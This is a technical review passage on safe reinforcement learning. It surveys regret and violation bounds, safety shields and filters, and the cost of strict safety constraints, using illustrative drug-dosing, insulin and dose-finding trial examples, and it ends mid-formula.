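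Strict caution about safety makes it harder to find the best policy, since uncertainty about a later cost can rule out the best current action. LSVI-NEW therefore adds exploration bonuses for uncertain costs at the current step, at later steps and at the first step, which determines the states the episode can reach.

With high probability, LSVI-NEW never breaks the limit at any step, and its regret is at most of the order

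n^(3/2) · H³ · √K / Δ_c,

ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Δ_c is the gap between the limit and the cost of the known safe plan, minus an allowance for how much the possible next states can differ. The corresponding bound without a safety constraint is n · H² · √K. The bound for LSVI-NEW also requires that actions with similar features have similar rewards and similar consequences.

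Shi and colleagues prove that, over enough episodes, any safe algorithm can lose at least H/(24Δ_c²) in reward, where H is the number of steps per episode and Δ_c is the margin between the agent's known safe plan and the safety limit. With ten steps per episode, this loss is about 42 points when Δ_c = 0.1 and more than 4,000 when Δ_c = 0.01, while one episode can earn at most 10. An agent whose only known safe plan is close to the limit therefore has to learn slowly.

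### Gaps between the available actions

LSVI-NEW and the 2021 algorithm both assume *star-convexity*, which means that every mixture of an available action and the known safe action is also available. A liquid drug satisfies this assumption because the doctor can give any amount between nothing and the full dose. If the best dose is 20 mg and the agent has so far certified only doses up to 16.7 mg as safe, it gives 16.7 mg and loses little. The assumption fails for a drug that comes only as 5 mg and 20 mg tablets, and for a car at a junction that can either wait for oncoming traffic or accelerate ahead of it but would crash at any speed in between.

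*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows why such gaps are a problem. Suppose the available actions lie between 0 and 1/3 or between 2/3 and 1, and the value of an action equals its size. The cost limit is 0.6, and the agent estimates that an action's cost is 0.9 times its size. The best certified action is then 2/3. If the estimated multiplier rises to 0.91, the agent loses the whole upper range and its best certified action falls to 1/3.

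Proofs of low regret require a limited number of value functions that can approximate every one the agent might estimate. With jumps like this one, the number needed can grow with the number of states. The 2021 proof used a count derived for problems without constraints, where the set of allowed actions never changes. Roknilamouki and colleagues correct the proof for star-convex action sets, which adds a factor of √log(1/τ) to the regret bound. This factor is only about 2 even for τ = 0.01.

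For action sets with gaps, they replace star-convexity with two local conditions. The agent must be able to make small changes to each known safe action in every direction, and to slightly scale back any action whose cost is close to the limit. The car at the junction meets both conditions, but the drug in tablet form does not, because the doctor cannot make small changes to the dose. In its first episodes, their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, tries random variations of the known safe action that are too small to break the limit. By the end of this phase, small changes in the estimated weights no longer add or remove whole groups of actions. The agent then looks for higher rewards among all certified actions.

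With high probability, NCS-LSVI stays within the limit at every step. Its regret is the reward lost in the first phase plus a term that grows with √K times a factor of about (1 + 1/τ)√log(1/τ). For four features, variations of size 0.05 and a scaling-back zone that starts 0.1 below the limit, the formula requires the first phase to last at least 20 million episodes, even without measurement noise.

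In a simulated driving test, a first phase of 2,000 episodes was enough for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and the car always kept to its lane. The agent had to learn only lane-keeping, because a separate module prevented collisions. Roknilamouki and colleagues also still assume that every state has a safe action, so their method cannot handle the strained state, which LSVI-NEW can avoid. Unlike LSVI-NEW, however, their method can handle the gap at the junction.

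### Sets in which the agent will probably stay

When almost any outcome is possible, a rule that requires every possible next state to be safe may certify no actions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability of leaving a safe region. A set of states is a *probabilistic controlled invariant set* if, from each state in it, some policy keeps the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

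The search starts with the set Ω of all states that are not themselves failures. For each state in Ω, the agent computes the highest probability of staying in Ω, working backwards from p_N(s) = 1:

pⱼ(s) = max over a of E[pⱼ₊₁(s′) | s, a].

Outside Ω, the value is always 0. The agent removes every state for which p₀ is below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation with the smaller set until no more states are removed. In a linear MDP, the expectation is linear in the features, so the agent can estimate it by least squares from recorded transitions and subtract an error margin, without knowing the transition probabilities or even the support.

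In the treatment example with N = 1 and ε = 25%, the ill, strained and recovered states form such a set, because a strained patient can avoid kidney failure the next day with probability 80%. The guarantee covers only N steps at a time, so a shield based on this set, like the per-step limit of 10%, permits the high dose on every ill day despite the risk over the whole course. With ε = 10%, the strained state is no longer in the set, so the shield forbids the high dose.

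If the agent uses the same data to choose a set and to check it, the set may pass the check by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to propose a set and an independent one to certify it, with new certification data for each update. The shield also needs an initial set of states with known safe actions.

The shield was tested on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. Two learning algorithms were each run 30 times, with and without the shield.

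| | Runs without violations | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (neural network), no shield | 9 | 23 |
| DQN with shield | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA (linear), no shield | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 | 20 |

Hashimoto and colleagues attribute SARSA's lower success rate to the shield blocking some of the fast movements the car needs to build momentum.

These results show that the shield can work in practice, but they do not test the theorem. For continuous states, the method divides the safe region into a grid and subtracts an allowance for differences within each cell. With the test's 108 features and 6,000 grid points, the formula gives an allowance well above 1. Subtracting that from a probability gives a negative number, so the theoretical version would have certified no state. The experiment instead used a tuning parameter to set its confidence margin.

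### Who supplies the structure, and can the agent detect an error?

In all three cases, the designer supplies the structure, and the guarantees assume it is correct. The methods differ in how much the designer has to know and in which mistakes in it the agent could detect.

| Structure | What the designer supplies | Errors that data can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored safety model | The relevant entries, with all probabilities and costs | Wrong predictions for actions the agent takes | Wrong predictions for actions it avoids |
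| Analogies | Which pairs behave alike, and the bound Δ | A mismatch between two pairs the agent has tried | A mismatch with a pair it has never tried |
| Linear features | The list of features | Measurements that do not fit the formula | A different pattern outside the measured range |

AlwaysSafe requires the most knowledge, but its small model makes exact predictions, so the agent can check them. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk of strain after a high dose, but strain follows in 30 out of 100 cases. The linear program has to match both the data and the small model, so once the data rule out a 10% risk for all the patients concerned, no plan that includes the high dose can satisfy its constraints. This would reveal the error, but only after 30 patients had suffered strain.

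Checking an analogy directly would mean taking the risk that the analogy is meant to avoid. A tightrope walker practises near the ground because the high rope is too dangerous to learn on, but practising there won't reveal whether the wind is stronger higher up. Animal trials have the same weakness when the animals break down a drug faster than people do. The agent can compare state-action pairs it already knows to be safe, but it most needs the analogy to hold for pairs it has avoided because they may be unsafe.

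Linear features require the least from the designer, and with more measurements than weights the agent can test whether the formula fits. But the formula lets the agent extrapolate far beyond its data. Suppose toxicity is proportional to the dose up to 10 mg and rises much faster after that. The 100 measurements at 5 mg don't show this, so the agent still certifies 16.7 mg as safe. If it raised the dose one milligram at a time and compared each result with its prediction, it would probably notice the change at 11 or 12 mg. None of the linear methods requires such a check. The check would require more patients at every step, and it would still come too late if toxicity jumped suddenly.

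## What strict safety costs in reward and learning time

An agent that raises a dose one milligram at a time is safer than one that extrapolates, but it gives many patients less than the best dose while it learns. Strict safety can have three drawbacks. *Forbidden reward* is the gap in reward between the best policy overall and the best policy the safety rule permits. *Regret* is the reward lost while learning. *Extra trials* are the additional episodes the agent needs because it has to learn about safety as well as reward.

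Forbidden reward is the only loss that always remains after learning ends. In the treatment example, the no-failure rule lowers the expected reward from 5.83 to 5, so even a hospital that knew every probability in the table would give up 0.83 points per patient. Regret per patient shrinks towards zero as the agent improves, and the extra trials happen only once. But if the certified safe set stays too small, part of the regret becomes permanent. Yang and colleagues' agent certified only 52% of the true safe set for the pendulum, so it could never use a better policy that passed through the other 48%.

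### The safety-filter theorem

A *safety filter* works much like a shield, replacing any unsafe action that the agent proposes. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that such a filter need not reduce the agent's final performance, though engineers often expect it to.

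They start from a *safety-critical MDP*, an ordinary MDP with an almost-sure constraint against ever entering a failure state. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes action a in state s. The filter is perfect, or "sufficiently permissive", if it meets two conditions in every viable state:

- φ(s, a) is always admissible.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already admissible.

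The *filtered MDP* is the environment as the agent experiences it through the filter. The agent may propose any action, but the next state and the reward depend on φ(s, a). If every episode starts in a viable state, three results follow from the theorem. The agent never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered MDP. And a policy within ε of the best in the filtered MDP is also within ε of the best policy that never fails, as long as it runs through the same filter.

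The proof, in the extended version of the paper (2025), compares two Bellman equations. The one for the filtered MDP is

V(s) = max over a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′) | s, φ(s, a)]}.

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the admissible ones, so the maximum is the same as if the agent chose directly among the admissible actions. Because the equation has only one solution, the two problems have the same optimal value.

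In the treatment example, a perfect filter could replace every high dose for an ill patient with a low dose. Both choices would then have the same effect, and the agent would learn a policy worth 5. The final reward would be the same if the filter withheld the drug instead, because the agent could still propose the low dose itself. But a filter that also forbade low doses would leave only withholding the drug, which takes ten days on average and earns 0. The filter also has to stay on after training, because the agent has never seen what a high dose does and may well propose one.

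Oh and colleagues say that their theorem corrects a "longstanding misconception" that safety must limit performance. Their claim holds for regret but not for forbidden reward, because the theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, which earns 5, rather than the best unconstrained policy, which earns 5.83. Their experiments don't measure that gap either. A simulated car with a filter earned at least as much as one without, but a crash ended the episode and all further reward for both cars, so the unfiltered car also had an incentive to avoid crashing.

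### Where the filter comes from

A perfect filter requires knowledge of which states are viable, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have. Oh and colleagues trained their filters for two million steps in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. They then compared the cars after 100,000 steps of training on one task and 150,000 on the other.

One of their filters simulates each proposed action, followed by 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can come to a stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. On one task it also learned faster than the unfiltered car, probably because it wasted no time on crashes. The other filter uses a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than with no filter. Oh and colleagues set its threshold by trying several values and keeping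 the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, which a hospital could not do without first causing violations.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the given simulator with a learned one. Its agent fits a model to some initial data, trains a filter inside that model until the filter passes a test, and then trains its policy with the filter active. The filter cannot prevent unsafe actions while the agent collects the initial data, because it has not been trained yet.

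In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) learn the filter from experience, including unsafe experience, and state that the theorem does not guarantee that the result is safe. They tested the filter on a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay out of a space representing a person. Falling over did not count as unsafe.

| Task | Controller | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 |
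| Walking | FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Walking after a push | No filter | 21.5% | 123 |
| Walking after a push | Simpler filter | 84.5% | 116 |
| Walking after a push | FAITH | 85.5% | 80 |

Enforcing safety reduced the return by 3% in ordinary walking. After a push it reduced the return by 35%, because the robot sometimes had to fall away from the person instead of keeping its balance. The simpler filter, which models the robot as a single moving point, was almost as safe and kept 94% of the return. Most of the loss therefore came from gaining one more percentage point of safety and somewhat smaller intrusions in the runs where every controller failed.

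Zhang and colleagues also tested a moving point that earns the most reward outside its safe range. They could calculate the best safe return for this task, −219, and FAITH reached −221. An overcautious filter reached only −241, while a lax one reached −187 but left the safe range in every run. Staying safe in this task therefore gives up at least 32 points of reward, and excess caution can lose another 22.

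The policy also has to train with the filter in place. On a driving task, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the policy trained without the filter, because it had not adapted to having its actions replaced.

### Learning about safety from violations

An agent with no filter and no known safe action cannot avoid every violation. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, ask how small the total violation can be. Their model has S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, for T = HK total steps. Each state has an unknown safety cost, which the agent observes with noise when it visits the state. If the cost exceeds the limit, the excess counts as a violation, and low costs elsewhere cannot offset it. The agent knows only that some safe policy exists from the starting state.

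Their algorithm, SUCBVI, presumes that everything is safe. It rules out a state once the data show with confidence that the cost is too high, and it rules out an action once it has seen that action lead to a ruled-out state. It then applies backward pruning and looks for the highest reward among the remaining actions. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ √(H³SAT) and total violation ≤ √(ST) + S²AH².

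(This regret bound is the one in the paper's abstract. The theorem itself has H² in place of H³.)

The average violation per step thus falls towards zero. The S²AH² term covers surprises. Each of the S²AH combinations of step, state, action and next state can surprise the agent only once and spoil at most one episode of H steps. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some gap, S divided by that gap replaces √(ST), and the total violation stops growing with T, apart from logarithms. But with 50 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the surprise term is one million. A trial with 1,000 patients has only 10,000 steps, so the bound is uninformative for it.

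SUCBVI also maximises reward without regard to safety in states where it has ruled out every action. For a strained patient, it could pick an action with a 50% risk of kidney failure over one with a 20% risk. FAITH handles this case better because its filter looks for the action with the least predicted harm.

Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better on violations in the worst case. If an algorithm always keeps its average regret below 1/24 of the number of steps in an episode, it incurs violations of order √(ST) on some problem. In the proof, most of the rewarding states are unsafe, but only by a margin that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. The agent has to visit them to find out whether one of them is safe. This difficulty arises with a toxicity score close to its limit, but hardly with death, which exceeds any limit by a wide margin.

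A second lower bound shows how a safety rule can make reward harder to learn. Suppose one drug cures 90% of patients and two others cure 50% and 51%. A standard trial (5% significance, 80% power) needs 17 patients per drug to distinguish the 90% drug from the 50% drug, and it loses about 7 cures. If the 90% drug is unsafe, the agent has to compare the other two, which takes about 39,000 patients per drug and loses about 390 cures. In the proof, an unsafe action is likewise so clearly the best that, without the constraint, regret can grow more slowly than √T. An algorithm that keeps its violations low enough cannot use this action, and on some problem its regret is at least of order √(HST).

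### Bounds for the problem at hand

These results describe the hardest problem of a given size. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, give bounds that are smaller for easier problems. Their algorithm, SVAE, also presumes that actions are safe until the data rule them out. Its regret is at most of order

√(SAH · min{V, K · Var\*}) + S√(AH³ · min{K, 𝒞}) + S²AH².

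- Var\* is the variance of the total reward per episode under whichever safe policy has the most variable results.
- V is the variance that the agent meets during learning, counting each episode only up to its first unsafe action.
- 𝒞 measures how hard it is to recognise the unsafe actions in states that safe policies can reach.

An action whose average cost exceeds the limit by x adds 1/x² to 𝒞. If an action is dangerous only because it can lead to a state with no safe action, it adds that state's total divided by the probability of reaching it. In the treatment example with a limit of zero, the three actions in the strained state have risks of 20%, 50% and 50%, for a total of 25 + 4 + 4 = 33. The high dose for an ill patient leads to strain half the time, so it adds 33/0.5 = 66. In a ten-day course, this dose is dangerous on every day except the last, when the course ends before the strain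 can do harm, so 𝒞 is 9 × 66 = 594.

The loss from identifying unsafe actions therefore stops growing after about 600 patients. If strain followed only one high dose in a thousand, the loss would keep growing for about 300,000 patients. SVAE does not use steady results as evidence of safety, because a dangerous action that rarely fails can look harmless until its first failure.

A safety rule can also make learning easier. If it removes the actions with unpredictable results, Var\* falls, and if Var\* is zero, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. Zuo and colleagues prove that unpredictable results and not knowing which actions are safe can each make learning harder. Even when safe policies have perfectly predictable rewards, any algorithm can lose reward while it finds out which actions are safe.

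Whether an algorithm permits violations while it learns depends mostly on what it knows at the start.

| Method | Safety knowledge at the start | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter (Oh and colleagues) | All viable states and admissible actions | None |
| ASE | Some safe pairs, analogies and which pairs cause immediate harm | None, with high probability |
| LSVI-NEW | One safe plan and all possible next states | None, with high probability |
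| Barrier learning | None | At most one failure per state-action pair |
| SUCBVI (Xiong and colleagues) | A safe policy exists | Order √(ST) + S²AH² |
| SVAE (Zuo and colleagues) | A safe policy exists | Order H√(SAK) + S²AH² |

### How many extra trials

If violations during exploration are acceptable, safety may require few extra episodes. Xiong and colleagues also study an agent that explores before it is given the reward. To find a policy within ε of the best safe one, the agent needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε² episodes, the same as without a safety rule, plus S²AH²/ε for safety. Both terms are multiplied by the same further factor. For 50 states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the safety term adds only 5%.

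Learning takes more samples when the final policy must keep strictly within a limit on average cost. The bound from Liu and colleagues grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if it can sample any state-action pair in a simulator. If a hospital lowers its limit on kidney failure from 10% to 1%, and low doses cause no kidney failure, ζ falls by a factor of ten and the number of samples rises by a factor of 100.

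Staying within the limit throughout learning can require even more samples or lose even more reward. For example, LB-SGD needs ε⁻² times as many samples, and regret in linear models can be higher when the known safe plan is close to the limit.

### The price of zero risk

To see how much the rules themselves reduce reward, suppose we know the treatment model exactly, so there is no regret and no extra trials. We vary only how fast patients recover without high doses. Suppose half of all kidney failures are partial, and the hospital counts a partial failure as 0.2 units of harm and a complete one as 1. An average failure then counts as 0.6 units, so a budget of 0.05 units per patient permits a failure risk of 8.3%. The table shows the best expected reward under each rule.

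| Daily chance of recovery with the best safe option | Zero risk | 5% risk limit | Budget of 0.05 units | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.42 | 5.83 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 5.83 |
| 5% | −10.00 | −5.25 | −2.08 | 5.83 |

When the safe option cures at least 24% of patients a day, none of the safety rules reduces the reward, because the best policy never uses the high dose. Below 24%, the unconstrained policy gives the high dose every day a patient is ill, with a failure risk of 16.7%. The 5% limit on that risk lets the doctor treat a random 30% of patients this way, which recovers 30% of the reward lost by banning the high dose. The harm budget allows this treatment for half of the patients and recovers half of the lost reward. If the hospital refuses to choose patients at random, it may recover less.

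When the safe option cures 20% a day, the zero-risk rule gives up 5 points of reward for each kidney failure it prevents, with each point worth one day of illness. The loss rises to 35 points at a daily cure rate of 10% and 95 points at 5%. Many patients would accept 95 more days of illness to keep their kidneys, so a large loss of reward is not by itself an argument against the rule.

### Telling cheap domains from dear ones

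A strictly safe agent never tries forbidden policies, so it cannot measure from its own data how much more reward they could earn. Sometimes a simple upper bound on reward is enough to show that the loss is small, without trying anything dangerous. No course of treatment can earn more than 9, the reward for recovery after a single day. If the safe option earned 8.9, the safety rule could reduce reward by at most 0.1. With a safe option that earns 5, the bound is 4, which is too loose to be useful.

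Better evidence would have to come from a reliable simulator or from records of patients whose doctors took the risk. A hospital could use either to estimate the best reward at limits of 0%, 1% and 5%. If the reward hardly rises as the limit is loosened, strict safety gives up little reward, but if it rises steeply just above zero, strict safety gives up a lot. Records can be misleading, however, if doctors gave the high dose mainly to the sickest patients.

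Regret and the number of extra trials depend on how often a dangerous action shows its danger and how far its constraint cost exceeds the limit. A reaction that affects one patient in five can be detected in far fewer trials than one that affects one in 100,000, unless a mechanism or an earlier warning sign reveals the rarer reaction. A known safe default action also helps.

The hospital should also count how many patients arrive with strained kidneys. The zero-risk rule offers no guidance for treating them, even if following it sacrifices little for the other patients.

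## Drug dosing with ordered patient states

Many dosing problems are easier than treating strained kidneys. If the only danger is too much drug in the blood, a doctor can rank patients by drug level, and at the same dose, a patient with a lower level is never in more danger than one with a higher level. With this order, each safety rule becomes a maximum dose, and withholding the drug can be a safe default.

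### A maximum dose for each rule

Suppose the body clears half of a drug each day, so that tomorrow's level is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where xₜ is today's level, uₜ is the dose and wₜ is an unpredictable rise, for example because the patient also takes another medicine with the same ingredient. The rise is 0 with probability 70%, 1 with probability 25% and 3 with probability 5%. The level must not exceed 10, and today it is 8. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

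Tomorrow, 4 of the 8 units will remain. The worst-case rule allows for a rise of 3, so the highest admissible dose is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. The doctor needs to check only the largest rise, since a dose that is safe with a rise of 3 is also safe with a smaller one. If the rule instead limits the probability of exceeding 10 tomorrow to 10%, the doctor can ignore the rise of 3 but not the rise of 1, so the highest admissible dose is 10 − 4 − 1 = 5.

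At any level x, both caps have the form 10 − 0.5x − q. Under the worst-case rule, q is the largest possible rise. Under a per-step chance constraint, q is a quantile, the smallest value that the rise exceeds with probability at most δ.

| Rule for tomorrow's level | q | Highest dose at level 8 | Chance of exceeding 10 at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 10 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Above 10 with probability at most 10% | 1 | 5 | 5% |
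| At most 10 on average | 0.4 | 5.6 | 30% |

The last row uses the average rise and permits the highest dose of the three. If the safety cost were instead 1 on each day above 10 and 0 on other days, a 10% limit on its average would give the same cap as the chance constraint.

When δ is below 5%, the doctor can no longer ignore the rise of 3, so the chance constraint and the worst-case rule give the same cap. As with other limits below the smallest possible risk, this holds only if the doctor doesn't randomise.

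The agreement also depends on the largest rise having a nonzero probability. If every rise between 0 and 3 were equally likely, the cap for δ = 5% would be 3.15 instead of 3, a negligible difference. If the rise followed a normal distribution, it would have no largest value, and the worst-case rule would forbid every dose, including zero.

A doctor who always gives the highest dose allowed under the 10% rule runs a 5% risk each day, or 40% over ten days. To keep the ten-day risk within 10%, the doctor can exceed the worst-case cap on only two days. The worst-case rule is safer but keeps the drug level lower, which matters if the drug works better at higher levels. At the worst-case cap, tomorrow's level averages 7.4, compared with 9.4 at the highest dose under the 10% rule.

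### When a one-day check is enough

If the doctor withholds the drug, a level of 10 or less becomes at most 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8. Every level up to 10 is therefore viable, and any dose that is sure to keep tomorrow's level at or below 10 is admissible. The doctor doesn't need backward pruning, because withholding the drug is always a safe way to continue from these levels.

*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) proves general theorems of this kind. The theorems cover systems in which a higher state, a larger input or a larger disturbance never leads to a lower next state, with safety limits under which every state below a safe one is also safe. Under these conditions, a designer can find all the viable states by considering only the smallest inputs and the largest disturbances. To check that an agent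 can stay within a proposed set, the designer needs to test only the set's highest states. For the drug, this takes one calculation, with a level of 10, no dose and a rise of 3.

When a patient's state includes more than one measurement, some states cannot be ranked against each other. A patient with more drug in the blood but less kidney strain is neither above nor below one with less drug and more strain. The viable set then has many highest states, which form a boundary that Saoud and Arcak approximate by a search. Their theorems cover only the worst case. The result that the two caps coincide below 5% comes from the arithmetic of this illustrative example, not from a published theorem about treatment.

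Checking only extreme disturbances is a mistake if the disturbances have no such order, according to *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026). Suppose a patient absorbs the most drug when stomach acidity is moderate. A doctor who checked only very low and very high acidity would miss the most dangerous case.

*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) assumes that a state ranked as safer is at least as likely to stay safe as one ranked below it. In its example of a braking car, more distance to an obstacle never lowers the chance of avoiding a collision. For drug levels, this assumption holds if two patients receive the same doses, but not under every policy. For example, a policy that gives 10 units at level 0 and nothing at level 8 puts the patient with less drug in more danger.

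Even with ordered states, withholding doses is safe only if the body clears the drug fast enough. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys clears only 20% a day. Five days with a rise of 3 each would then take the level from 0 to about 10.1 without any doses, so no level is viable under the worst-case rule. A one-day check would still permit a dose of 7 units at level 0. With a maximum rise of 3, withholding works only if the body clears at least 3 of the 10 units in a day.

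### When too little is also dangerous

Now suppose the drug also fails if its level is too low, so the level has to stay between 8 and 10. At today's level of 8, the dose must be at least 4 if there is no rise, but at most 3 if the rise is 3. No dose meets both requirements, so the worst-case rule forbids them all. A 5% limit on the probability of leaving the range allows any dose from 4 to 5, because the level then leaves the range only when the rise is 3.

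The general condition is simple. If the range runs from a to b and the rise from w_min to w_max, a safe dose has to lie between

a − 0.5x − w_min and b − 0.5x − w_max.

Whatever the current level, a dose can be safe in the worst case only if the permitted range, b − a, is at least as wide as the spread of the disturbances, w_max − w_min. A chance constraint only requires the range to be as wide as some interval that contains the rise with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the range is 2 wide and the full spread is 3, but the two most likely rises are only 1 apart and together have a probability of 95%.

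Withholding the drug is no longer a safe default either. From level 8, it lowers the level to between 4 and 7, which is always too low. The 5% rule can be applied every day, since a suitable dose exists at every level it can lead to, but over ten days the level has a 40% chance of leaving the range at least once.

To satisfy the worst-case rule, a doctor has to widen the range or narrow the spread. A dose of exactly 4 would be safe if the patient stopped taking the other medicine whenever it could cause a rise above 2.

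### Insulin

Insulin doses must keep blood glucose within a range, because too little insulin leaves glucose high and too much causes hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), a controller called TSODE checks each dose against a learned model that predicts glucose. It uses conformal prediction to estimate how far off the forecast may be, and reduces or rejects any dose that could cause hypoglycaemia.

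This check restores the order because it guards only against hypoglycaemia, which more insulin never makes less likely. It therefore works as a dose cap, and the agent has to learn from the reward to avoid high glucose. TSODE was tested in the UVa/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It kept glucose in range for longer than the methods it was compared with, and reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia by more than 60%. These results are encouraging, but a conformal margin is reliable only for patients who resemble those in the calibration data.

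*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a simulator for testing agents on patients who differ from those they trained on. At each step, the agent recommends an insulin dose and a meal size, up to a maximum for that patient. The simulator blocks doses or meals that come too close together. It also supplies background insulin every minute, so the patient still receives some insulin when the agent recommends no extra. If glucose is already falling, a meal may be the safer action.

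The testbed assumes that patients follow every recommendation, but the amounts they eat and inject still vary at random. The standard deviation is 10% of the amount for meals and 1% for insulin. A planned meal of 50 grams of carbohydrate therefore contains between 40 and 60 grams about 95% of the time, and one of 100 grams contains between 80 and 120. Unlike in the drug example, the spread grows with the size of the action, so smaller meals make it easier to stay within a narrow range.

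### Trials with one dose per patient

A phase I trial looks for a safe dose of a new drug, usually the *maximum tolerated dose* (MTD). This is the highest dose with an acceptable probability of a serious side effect, known as a *dose-limiting toxicity* (DLT). If each participant receives one dose and has one outcome, the trial is a one-step problem for each participant, not a full MDP. One participant's reaction changes what the doctor knows about the drug, but not the next participant's health. Viability doesn't matter here because no dose can lead a participant into a state without safe options later.

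Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, defines the MTD in a way that makes it a dose cap under a per-step chance constraint. Toxicity is a score that varies around an average f(x) at dose x, with standard deviation σ, and a DLT occurs when the score reaches a threshold η. If the acceptable DLT probability is 30%, the MTD is the dose at which

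f(x) + 0.52σ = η,

because a normally distributed score exceeds its average by more than 0.52 standard deviations 30% of the time. Suppose the average score equals the dose, η is 10 and σ is 2. The MTD is then about 8.95. At a dose of 10, where the average score reaches the threshold, half of the patients would have a DLT.

In a trial, the doctor doesn't know f and so doesn't know the cap. Lee uses a rule called *escalation with overdose control*, which picks a dose that has only a probability α of being above the true MTD, given the data so far. With α = 25%, this is equivalent to treating one unit of overdose as three times as bad as one unit of underdose. A trial needs both the 30% limit, which covers chance in patients' outcomes, and the 25% limit, which covers uncertainty about f.

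Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, also keep the two apart. In their model, a dose with relative strength g, between 0 and 1, produces a toxicity of g times a patient-specific average plus noise, so higher doses make toxicity both larger and less predictable. A dose is safe if

g · (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where m is the patient's average toxicity at full strength, κ measures the noise and τ is the limit. Zero dose always passes. For m = 0.5, κ = 0.2, τ = 0.4 and δ = 5%, the cap is 40% of full strength. A rule that limited only the average would permit 80%, and with symmetrical noise half of all such patients would then exceed the limit. Because the algorithm doesn't know m, it uses the highest value that fits the data at a second confidence level.

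In simulations, this algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the average. The gap reflects the choice of rule, since the other method was not designed to control individual outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano used artificial data and battery-charging records, and left tests on clinical data for future work.

### What order adds to learning

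When toxicity never falls as the dose rises, an agent can certify a range of doses as safe at once. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) uses this idea in an algorithm called M-SafeUCB. For each type of patient, the algorithm finds the highest dose whose upper confidence bound on toxicity meets the limit. Among these doses, it tries the one with the most uncertain result. It needs no Lipschitz constant and no search for expanders, though it still assumes that toxicity changes smoothly.

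Order also lets the agent reach every safe region. If a zero dose is safe for every type of patient, the agent can start at zero for each type and work upwards without crossing an unsafe region. Losalka and Scarlett prove that, with high probability, M-SafeUCB chooses only safe doses and locates the whole boundary between safe and unsafe doses with increasing accuracy.

Losalka and Scarlett tested M-SafeUCB on a simulated drug whose toxicity depends on the dose multiplied by the patient's age. The algorithm found the boundary between safe and unsafe doses almost exactly and never tried an unsafe dose. SafeOpt, a similar method that doesn't use order, was about as safe and accurate but took much longer to compute, and it did worse when its Lipschitz constant was too low. The simulation is not very realistic, because even a zero dose has a toxicity of 0.5, and the limit is 0.9. The basic algorithm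 also chooses which type of patient to treat next, whereas a trial usually has to take patients as they arrive. Losalka and Scarlett describe a version for that case but did not test it.

### SAFE-T

In *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) look for a dose that is both safe and effective. They point out that above a certain dose, some newer drugs become no more effective, or even less effective, so the highest safe dose may not be the best one. Their method, SAFE-T, models the probability of toxicity and the probability that the treatment works with separate Gaussian processes. It doesn't require either probability to rise with the dose.

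A trial with SAFE-T has four stages:

1. The first few participants receive the lowest dose, which the doctors presume to be safe.
2. Each new participant may receive a dose already tried in the same subgroup or the next higher one, if it passes the safety test. SAFE-T picks the highest such dose if it is new to the subgroup, and otherwise the one with the most uncertain toxicity.
3. After a set number of participants, it looks for the most effective dose among those that pass the test.
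4. At the end, it recommends a dose for each subgroup by weighing toxicity against effectiveness.

The safety test requires

μ + νσ ≤ Φ⁻¹(τ),

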